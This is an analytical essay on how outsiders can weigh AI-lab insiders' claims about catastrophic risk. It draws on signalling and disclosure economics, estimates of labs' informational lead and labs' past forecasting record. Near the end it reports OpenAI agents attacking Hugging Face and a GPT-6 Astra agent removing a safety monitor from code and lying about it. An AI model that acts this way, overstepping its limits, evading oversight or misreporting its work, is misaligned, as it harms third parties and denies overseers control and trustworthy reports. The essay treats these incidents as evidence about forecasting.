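Most people don't do this arithmetic, and experiments suggest that they discount advice imperfectly. In *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, listeners partly discounted recommendations that suited a biased expert, but could still be persuaded by them. Partial discounting roughly fits the formula, though the experiment doesn't show that they discounted by the right amount. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on advisers who revealed a conflict of interest. People could trust the advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because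 they felt obliged to help the adviser. Telling an audience about an employee's shares may therefore not be enough for them to discount her views correctly.

### What an interested expert can credibly say

The formula treats the bias as fixed, but insiders can adapt. An insider who knows that listeners will discount her estimate can exaggerate to make up for it, and listeners who realise this can discount it further. Economists study this problem as cheap talk, meaning statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener can't check. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue against both the economists who assume that such talk generally works and those who assume that it is never credible.

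Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the classic analysis of how much an expert can convey when her interests differ somewhat from the listener's. Suppose a lab knows how strict a safety rule ought to be, on a scale from 0 to 10, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. Both want a stricter rule when the danger is greater, but the lab always wants one that is 1 point laxer than the regulator would choose with the same information.

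1. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a lab that knew the right answer was 7 would say 6.
2. The regulator would expect this and add a point, so the lab would say 5 instead. This would continue until the numbers meant nothing.
3. The lab can still say truthfully whether the right answer is above or below 7. The regulator then picks the middle of the range, which is 8.5 for "above" and 3.5 for "below".
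4. A lab that knows the right answer is 8 wants a rule of 7. It admits that the answer is above 7, because 8.5 is closer to what it wants than 3.5 is.
5. A lab that knows the right answer is 6 wants 5, so it truthfully says "below". At exactly 7 the lab wants 6, which is equally far from both rules, and this is why the dividing line has to be at 7.

The lab admits serious danger in step 4 because hiding it would produce a rule too lax even for the lab. An equation in Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), shows how the size of the disagreement limits the number of messages the lab can credibly use. If the lab wants a rule 1 point laxer than the listener does, it can use at most two. At half a point it can use three, and at 2.5 points or more nothing it says is credible. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that experts can convey more when their interests are closer to the listener's.

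This suggests that outsiders should take an insider's "10%" less literally than her broader claim that the danger is serious. It also suggests that even a well-informed insider can convey little to people whose aims are very different from hers.

Some speakers want the same response whatever the truth is. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the example of workers who all want the highest possible wage. If talk were their only way to show ability, they would all make whatever claim paid best, and employers would learn nothing. Similarly, regulators would learn nothing from talk alone if a company wanted the weakest possible rules however dangerous its models were.

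Even an interested source may be able to rank two things credibly. In an example from Wolitzky's notes, a seller has two products and doesn't care which one a customer buys. The customer can believe him when he says which is better, and the probability of a purchase rises from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a lab might be believable when it says that its model is more dangerous in cyberattacks than in biology, even if nobody trusts its estimate of either risk. But the lab must have nothing to gain from ranking one risk above the other.

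A regulator can also compare two labs' reports. If both labs have seen the same evidence, she could threaten to impose a rule they would both hate if the reports differ. Each lab would then have a good reason to be honest as long as it expected the other to be. Wolitzky warns that the simplest version of this argument isn't necessarily realistic. Real labs see different evidence, so the regulator might punish them for an honest disagreement.

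Communication can also fail because listeners refuse to listen. Sobel points out that talk can always end up conveying nothing, even if both sides want exactly the same thing. If outsiders dismiss everything insiders say as marketing, insiders have no reason to choose their words carefully, and outsiders will then be right to ignore them.

### When silence counts as evidence

A lab can sometimes prove its claims by publishing test results that others can check. It can't easily lie about these results, but it can withhold them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, withholding results doesn't mislead people.

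Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are in it, and he can't lie on the label. If he writes "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, she concludes the box is empty. Sellers know buyers think this way, so they reveal the true number.

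The same reasoning applies to a lab that measures how often its model breaks safety rules. A lab that gets 0%, the best possible result, will publish it. Outsiders then know that any lab that doesn't publish did worse, so a lab with 1% will publish to avoid being mistaken for one with 20%. The lab with the next-best result has the same reason to publish, and so on until only the worst lab gains nothing by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

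In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a buyer who assumes that a salesman is hiding something unfavourable whenever he holds information back. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". It depends on the buyer being able to check the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, which outsiders usually can't do with a lab. If they don't know whether a lab ran a test, one that withheld a bad result can look like one that never ran the test.

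Grossman's result also depends on claims being easy to check. A seller can guarantee a diamond's weight, but a patient can't verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A lab's claim that "our model is safe" is like the doctor's, while "the model tried to switch off its monitor in three of 1,000 runs" is more like the diamond's weight, provided that somebody outside the lab can repeat the test.

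Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review many other reasons why sellers stay silent. Several could apply to AI labs:

- **Cost:** if publishing is expensive, only sellers with good enough results will bother.
- **Inattention:** customers may not notice that a result is missing, or may not realise what its absence suggests.
- **Harm to the whole industry:** cigarette makers were all reluctant to reveal the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others. A careful lab might hide an alarming result for the same reason, if publishing it would frighten customers away from every lab's models.

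A lab may also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Publishing exactly how a model hacked a bank could help criminals do the same, and publishing details of a training method could help competitors. The more often labs also withhold good results for such reasons, the less outsiders can infer from a lab's silence.

Suppose 100 labs run a safety test, 50 get an alarming result, and all 50 say nothing. If the other 50 all publish, outsiders can be sure that any silent lab got an alarming result. If secrecy keeps 10 of those other labs from publishing, 50 of the 60 silent labs, or 83%, have an alarming result. If it keeps 40 from publishing, the figure is 50 of 90, or 56%. That is only slightly higher than the 50% outsiders would have guessed before knowing a lab was silent, so they learn very little from its silence.

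An independent inspector could help by reading a lab's secret results and publishing only a verdict, but Dranove and Jin point out that inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. Forcing labs to publish everything could backfire. They might avoid tests that could embarrass them, just as a drug company that had to reveal all its findings might run fewer studies of side effects.

Even a lab that publishes a lot can mislead. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the facts the salesman knows, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer should assume that the facts he left out are no better than the worst one he reported. A hundred-page safety report could also contain only the most favourable results if the lab ran many more tests than it describes.

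Outsiders can infer different things from a source's silence depending on what the source wants people to believe. If a lab that wants to reassure people withholds a result, outsiders should suspect that it is alarming. If an insider who wants to alarm people says that unpublished results would terrify them, but withholds those results when she could safely release them, outsiders should suspect that the results are less terrifying than she claims. But a confidentiality agreement may leave an employee no choice about what to reveal, in which case outsiders can infer little about her honesty from her silence.

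### Statements against interest

Courts have long dealt with informed but interested witnesses. American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of its content. One exception applies when the speaker isn't available to testify and the statement was so damaging to her money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

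Wolitzky describes a similar idea in the theory of cheap talk. If everyone knows that a speaker wants to raise the listener's estimate, it seems natural to believe her when she admits that the true value is as low as possible.

The formula also implies that a statement is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who would have preferred to say something else. Suppose the professor still has a prior of 5%, every variance is 1, and an insider says the risk is 10%. If he expected her to be biased towards reassurance by 0.5, he should move to 7.4%. If he expected the same amount of bias towards alarm, he should move only to 5.4%.

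Outsiders can't easily tell what an insider would have preferred to say, since even people in finance disagree about whether warnings of extinction attract investors. An insider's interests can also conflict. An engineer who criticises her employer might risk her bonus but win the admiration of friends who share her worries. Outsiders therefore need to work out which statement would harm her interests more before they hear what she says.

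Actions with a clear cost are easier to interpret. A lab that delays a profitable model gives up revenue, and an employee who resigns in protest gives up her salary. But a cost alone isn't enough. Sobel explains that education can signal a worker's ability to employers only if able workers find it easier to get. Otherwise everyone would get the same education, and employers would learn nothing from it. Likewise, a resignation is good evidence of worry only if a worried employee finds it easier to leave than a calm one does. An employee with a better job offer might have left anyway, and a delay is weak evidence if the model wasn't ready.

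When an insider speaks against her own interest, that is good evidence that she is sincere, but she can still be mistaken. Journalists are also more likely to report an insider who speaks against her employer than one who agrees with it. If a lab has 3,000 employees and 1% of them hold unusually alarming views for no good reason, there are still 30 such people for journalists to interview.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

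An observation helps to show whether insiders' views come from knowledge or bias only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. If it is three times as likely under the knowledge explanation as under the bias explanation, seeing it should triple the odds in favour of knowledge.

Some observations could also help estimate the terms in the weighting formula. If past forecasts missed in the same direction on average, the average miss is a rough guide to the expected bias. The variation in that average across labs gives an idea of the bias variance. How much outsiders change their minds after a lab publishes its evidence shows how large their prior variance should have been.

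Comparisons within a single lab would be especially useful, because colleagues can differ in both their access to information and the number of shares they own. A new researcher who tests unreleased models may have excellent access but few shares, while a long-serving salesperson may have the opposite. If they disagree about risk, it would help to know whether their colleagues' views vary with access or with shares.

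The table sets out what each explanation predicts, for alarmed and reassuring insiders alike.

| Observation | Knowledge predicts | Bias predicts | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy record | Insiders forecast checkable events better than well-informed outsiders | Insiders do no better, or do worse where they have most at stake | Skill at short-term forecasts may not extend to catastrophe |
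| Direction of errors | Errors fall on both sides of the truth | Errors lean towards what suits the forecaster | One surprise can push everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction |
| Agreement after disclosure | Outsiders move towards insiders' views once they see the evidence | Outsiders see the evidence and keep their own views | Labs choose what to publish, and other news arrives at the same time |
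| Agreement across labs | Staff with similar evidence agree, even if their companies' interests differ | Views follow each company's interests | Labs may have different evidence, or may share the same interests |
| Differences within a lab | Views vary with access to results | Views vary with shares, rank and loyalty | Senior staff often have both more access and more shares |
| Views after leaving | People keep their views until new evidence changes them | Views drift towards what suits the new job | Worried people may be more likely to leave, and contracts may limit what they say |

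## How large the labs' informational lead is, and how long it lasts

The professor in the weighting example had to guess how far a lab's private evidence could move a reasonable person's estimate. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders try to measure something similar in months. They imagine that an outside researcher could either take a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and see its private information, or look into a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know some months from now. Buck's median guess is that the crystal ball would have to show him what he will know in 2.5 months to be as useful as the private information for making AI go well.

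Buck isn't very sure of this number. It is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked, but he hasn't done a proper survey and says he would like someone to. The number also reflects his own position. He talks to researchers at frontier labs all the time and hears a lot of rumours, so a professor who relies on published papers is probably further behind. Information can also be useful without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. A researcher who learned which safety methods a lab had already tried could choose a better project and still think catastrophe just as likely as before.

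### What insiders learn early

Buck and Anders think the most important private information is about safety practice, including how a company fixes problems that come up in training. Their main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Labs also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and how they combine the two could affect whether a model learns to scheme against its developers. One commenter on their post thought character training was already fairly open, since OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave and Anthropic has worked on an open implementation. But a specification describes the result a lab wants, and outsiders would still have to guess much of the method.

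Some lab employees Buck knows have moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of what they learned at work. Others told him the private information didn't make a big difference. This is informal evidence from one man's acquaintances, and Buck doesn't say whether the people who changed their minds became more worried or less. Still, if the labs were hiding something that would settle the question, more of the people who had seen it should have changed their views a lot.

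Capabilities come second in the ranking, because employees can use models or hear about them before the public does. Algorithms come last. Buck thinks that no publicly known change in model architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's model from 2018, matters much for understanding alignment. He does name three technical secrets that would have been worth knowing early:

- Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text, before DeepMind published them.
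- OpenAI knew early how much models improve when reinforcement learning teaches them to write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.
- OpenAI staff probably also learned well before others that more reinforcement learning on long tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains.

The last of these would have been a reason for calm, since it suggested slower progress. All three are now largely public.

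### How long labs have kept models to themselves

The delays in the table come from Buck and Anders, except the last, which comes from reporting on Anthropic's unreleased models that I discuss below.

| Model | Start of the delay | End of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finishes pretraining, the long first stage of training | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | An early version, Q*, exists by November 2023 | Public release in September 2024 | At least 10 months |
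| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff begin using it | Anthropic publishes test results | About 1 month |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training ends in July 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November | More than 3 months |

These delays measure different things, so they don't show a steady trend. GPT-4 needed more training after pretraining, so staff spent part of the seven months with an unfinished model. The figure for Mythos Preview is short partly because it only counts the time until the test results were published. Outsiders could read about the model after a month but couldn't try it.

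When Buck wrote, he thought that competition had closed most of the gap in capabilities, because labs tended to release models soon after testing them. He also points out that early access doesn't always bring foresight. The success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it.

### What open-weight models can show

Buck doubts that the labs have much "secret sauce", partly because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind the closed ones. Open-weight developers have less computing power and worse data, so if the closed labs also had large secret advantages, the open-weight models should be much further behind.

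However, the gap between open and closed models can understate how much the labs keep secret. Developers of open models probably use a lot of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), which lets them copy abilities without discovering the methods behind them. One commenter argued that these developers also concentrate on coding and similar tasks, and are more likely to train on benchmark questions, so their models would look worse on other tasks. The public gap also leaves out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open model matches it in August, the public gap is five months, but the lab's staff had the model seven months before the open model caught up.

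The gap can also overstate how much labs keep secret, because an open developer who knew every trick would still have fewer chips. Another commenter believed that labs had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, but couldn't reconcile this with how well open models perform. He wondered whether distillation explained their performance, whether they were worse than they looked, or whether the secrets didn't matter much. None of this evidence covers safety practice, where Buck thinks insiders know most.

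### What changed in autumn 2026

Buck expected the labs' informational lead to shrink while competition forced quick releases, then grow if one company pulled ahead by using its AI to speed up its research. That company could keep its best models for internal use without falling behind. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 partly fits this prediction.

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the assessment identified three recent models that Anthropic hadn't released. Model 2 had finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 had therefore gone unreleased for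 longer than Buck's 2.5 months. Outsiders did know something about it, because Anthropic's August report described a Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", as Zvi notes in his AI newsletter *Anthropic Risk Report*, and this is probably the same system.

Including unreleased models only modestly changed the estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. The public documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had said that Anthropic's capabilities were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR included the newer unreleased models and got 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the unreleased models did affect how people could interpret the trend. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one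 jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, but the internal results made that argument untenable.

Well-connected people did not always foresee this. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Buck at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Because this was a forecast, its accuracy depended on his foresight as well as his access to information.

Anthropic also told the public less than it knew. Its August report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,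 research group says*. Outsiders waited about three months for this correction. Even after seeing the private evidence, METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, though it added that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

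### OpenAI publishes an internal measure

Later in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's main measure of progress in pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. Labs usually treat such figures as trade secrets.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over a text the model hasn't trained on, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which, with natural logarithms, correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token. A later model reached about 0.76, or 47%, and started producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

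Outsiders learned from the figures something OpenAI's staff could have seen for years. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period must have come from other kinds of training. The score then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, and an internal model scored better still.

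Log-perplexity gives only a partial view of what the models can do, because reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without improving its log-perplexity. Scores from different labs are also hard to compare. Microsoft was able to make a direct comparison because it had access to OpenAI's test text (a snapshot of OpenAI's own code) and split text into tokens the same way. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

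Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Although he knew an unreleased model's score long before his readers did, he could predict hardly better than they could which dangerous abilities would appear at the next score, and that is the question that matters most for catastrophic risk.

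Anthropic hadn't published comparable figures when Zvi wrote. He suggests securities law might explain this, because the company had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December. If so, outsiders can infer very little from its silence.

### Reporting duties and outside evaluators

According to Buck and Anders, California's SB-53 also requires companies to report every three months on the risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so officials see them first. Even if the office published each report immediately, a result from the start of the period could be three months old, which is slightly longer than the lead Buck estimates.

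Outside evaluators see much more than the public does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, when METR checked an earlier Anthropic risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that these employees can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

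People like these help separate knowledge from bias because they have inside access but aren't paid by the labs. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from labs, although it accepts free use of their models. It also depends on the labs for continued access, which could make it reluctant to offend them.

Evaluators can publish their conclusions much sooner than the evidence behind them. METR finished its work on Anthropic's acceleration on 29 October and published a week later. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could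 help others go faster. Both reasons could apply for years, so even an outsider who could see what will be public in 2.5 months might not see this evidence. METR could at least tell readers that its findings depended on redacted evidence.

Even with this access, METR remained unsure of the answers to some of its main questions. It revised its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down several times as it received more detailed information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. An insider who has seen the same data may therefore know much more than outsiders and still not know what to conclude.

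### What employees don't see

Labs keep some information from their own staff. Buck guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and someone like him doesn't. If foresight is proportional to information, the chief executive's lead over someone like Buck would be less than five months. METR's roughly 15 interviews at Anthropic also excluded particularly sensitive topics, and the company withheld a few relevant facts altogether.

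Lab employees rely on rumours for news of rival labs, which can be informative but are unreliable. Buck often hears about one company from people at another, and one commenter thought far more secrets pass between labs than from labs to the public. But Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about its work on chain-of-thought training. Someone at Anthropic might have felt fully informed about the field without ever having heard of that work.

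Commenters raised other points that a figure in months leaves out. People inside a lab may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so they get early hints as well as early results. They can also run their own experiments, which teaches them more than reading about someone else's. But employees who are sure their company has the answer may ignore good research from outside.

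### Why 2.5 months can be worth more than before

A 2.5-month lead matters more when AI progress is faster. One measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that horizons were growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. At the recent rate, horizons grow about 62% in 2.5 months, compared with about 26% at the earlier rate. The post projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress there has sped up instead.

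If a lab job is worth 2.5 months of foresight, the professor can better estimate how much a lab's evidence could move him by looking at how much his own estimate usually changes in 2.5 months. Suppose it typically moves by 0.3 in log-odds, which would take him from 5% to 6.6%. His prior variance is then 0.3², or 0.09, rather than the 1 in the earlier example. With the other variances still at 1, a single insider's opinion gets a weight of about 4% instead of one third. If she says the risk is 20%, and he expects no bias in either direction, he should move from 5% to only 5.3%, compared with 8.1% under the earlier variance.

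If news now arrives twice as fast, his prior variance doubles to 0.18 and he should move to 5.6%. He should use a larger variance if he follows the field less closely than Buck does, or if he thinks the lab has important evidence that it will never publish. Early access alone can't easily explain a disagreement that has lasted for years, because outsiders would have caught up long ago with anything the labs later released.

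## How well labs have predicted their own systems

An insider who learned nothing before outsiders did could still judge the danger better than they do if her work had taught her to predict what AI models will do next. The obvious test is how accurate labs' past forecasts were. Labs have forecast how training runs would turn out, when AI would reach particular abilities, how the public would respond and what might go wrong, and they have been much more accurate on some of these than others.

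### Training loss and test scores

Labs are very good at predicting a model's loss, which is another name for its log-perplexity. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company explains how it forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted a curve to the smaller models and extended it:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the company used. The constants a and b describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as computing power increases.

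Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4's computing power is 1, a is 0.3, b is −0.1 and c is 0.6. Models with a hundred-millionth, a millionth and a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power would have losses of 2.49, 1.79 and 1.35. Each hundredfold increase in computing power removes 37% of the loss above 0.6, so two more increases give a forecast of 0.90 for GPT-4. OpenAI made its real forecast shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate.

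The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. It found that the average of −ln(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, falls along a similar curve. For example, if a thousandfold increase in computing power raises a typical pass rate from 10% to 50%, the next thousandfold increase should raise it to about 81%. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. They were close for most of the problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

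OpenAI could use this method only on problems that every model, including the small ones, solved at least once in many attempts. The method can therefore show how much better a larger model will get at something, but not whether that model will do something no smaller one could. Such new abilities are the main concern of people who worry about catastrophe.

Trends can also reverse. On Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. Anyone extending that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better.

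Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict for another reason, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They depend on the probability a model assigns to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. A model that assigns 40% to the right answer will get the question right if the wrong answers have 35%, 15% and 10%, but will get it wrong if they have 45%, 10% and 5%.

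OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to record predictions for a range of abilities before training large models, and hoped other labs would do the same. No public register of such predictions is known. The loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 are results, not forecasts, but they show how a simple forecast would have failed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the old trend from February to November 2026 would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the new trend gives about 0.12.

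The GPT-4 method may still work despite this, because it relates loss to computing power rather than to the date. But a lab that can predict loss from computing power still has to guess how much computing power it will have, which better methods its researchers will find, and what a model with a given loss can do. Pachocki called the last of these "not at all clear a priori".

### Forecasts with a deadline

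Lab leaders have also made public forecasts with dates attached. These are three of the best known:

| Forecast | Deadline | Who has judged it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei, March 2025) | June to September 2025 | Amodei and several outsiders, who disagree | Missed on most readings |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic, March 2025) | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Nobody yet | Still open |
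| Automated research intern (OpenAI, autumn 2025) | September 2026 | OpenAI | Met, by its own measurements |

Amodei made the first forecast on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and said it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

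He didn't say whose code he meant, but for the software industry as a whole, the forecast was far too early. Six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI had generated only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the gap between the forecast and that estimate is very large.

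Amodei preferred to judge the forecast by Anthropic and some companies it works with, where he said it was "absolutely true". When his interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said he meant "many teams", and "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the claim about seven months after the forecast, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the code that staff merged into a shared codebase. The share came closer to 90% only if it included code such as single-use scripts. An Anthropic employee had repeated the 90% figure at a conference, so even insiders can get a simple fact about their company wrong, or at least state it misleadingly.

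Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged in May 2026, 14 months after Amodei's forecast. The company considers this figure conservative, partly because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than from people. Some engineers had gone further by then. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). The change Amodei predicted was therefore happening, but more slowly than he had forecast.

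Redwood's author had expected the forecast to fail and claimed "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei for this. A forecaster earns one bit over another by giving the actual outcome twice the probability. The author supposes that Amodei saw a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of failure. A sceptic would then earn one bit by giving failure 70%.

The second, much more ambitious forecast came in March 2025, when Anthropic told the White House that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It defined these as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, this definition comes from an essay in which Amodei also expects the systems to work alone for days or weeks and to write extremely good novels.

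Amodei gave a longer timeline when he spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations that month. He expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", with 70% or 80% confidence. If they arrive in 2028, that will fit this forecast but not his written one. He moved the date again in June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if current trends lasted "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028.

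Some of what Anthropic predicted has already happened. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But he wrote that AIs were still remarkably bad at writing, which doesn't fit Anthropic's prediction about novels. The Redwood author gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and suggested judging it false if AI is still clearly unable to automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by July 2027.

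The author also worked out what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right. For instance, AI should have made research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff that month, and the median answer was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. If that estimate is accurate, the company was ahead of schedule. However, Anthropic thinks its staff overestimated the effect, as people often do when judging their own productivity.

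Of the three forecasts, OpenAI's forecast of an AI research intern is the only one that the company making it met on time. In October 2025, Sam Altman set the deadline, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

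Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The measurements are open to dispute because an AI classifier decided whether the agents had succeeded, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the definition, since a human intern also needs help, but a stricter evaluator might have limited how much help was allowed.

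### How the public would respond

OpenAI based the original ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, whose loss and test scores it already knew, but ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who built it, as Buck and Anders noted. Those numbers measured how well the model predicted text, not how much people would enjoy talking to it.

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT, but delayed its release by roughly six months. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company wasn't sure the model was safe or that it wanted to "kick off a race". If that was the thinking at the time, Anthropic partly foresaw how a popular chatbot would affect the industry. But he said this more than two years after ChatGPT had started such a race, and people easily remember their past expectations as more accurate than they were.

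He has also said that people find unexpected uses for every new model, and that developers don't truly know what a model can do until they have "deployed to a million people". This weakens the case for insiders' judgment, because once a million people have a model, outsiders can study its effects too. In an interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", but that he might not have predicted how far it would go in coding. A two-year error is small for a forecast about 2040, but it is as long as the whole period covered by Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI.

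### What would go wrong

Anthropic has made at least one safety forecast that came true. Its safety rules include a level called ASL-3, for models that could help an unskilled person do chemical or biological weapons work that normally requires expert training. Amodei said in March 2025 that the company's models "may actually hit that this year", and Anthropic moved to ASL-3 later that year. But he gave no probability, and Anthropic itself decided when to apply the level.

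It's harder to say whether labs foresaw the failures they have since disclosed. OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and the spread of weapons among the risks the company foresaw. Such a list helps in deciding what to test, but its categories are so broad that it can hardly turn out to be wrong. Listing cybersecurity as a risk in 2023 is not the same as predicting that a company's own agents would attack another company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

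OpenAI's response suggests that it hadn't expected that failure, or had thought it very unlikely. It temporarily shut down part of its training system, then restored it with much tighter restrictions and extended its monitoring. If OpenAI had expected the attack, it would probably have taken these precautions earlier. But it might also have known about the risk and accepted it, and outsiders can't tell which is true without a record of what staff believed beforehand.

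In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Many safety researchers had warned that AI systems might avoid supervision, so this general kind of failure was no surprise. A useful forecast would have included how often agents would do this and under which conditions.

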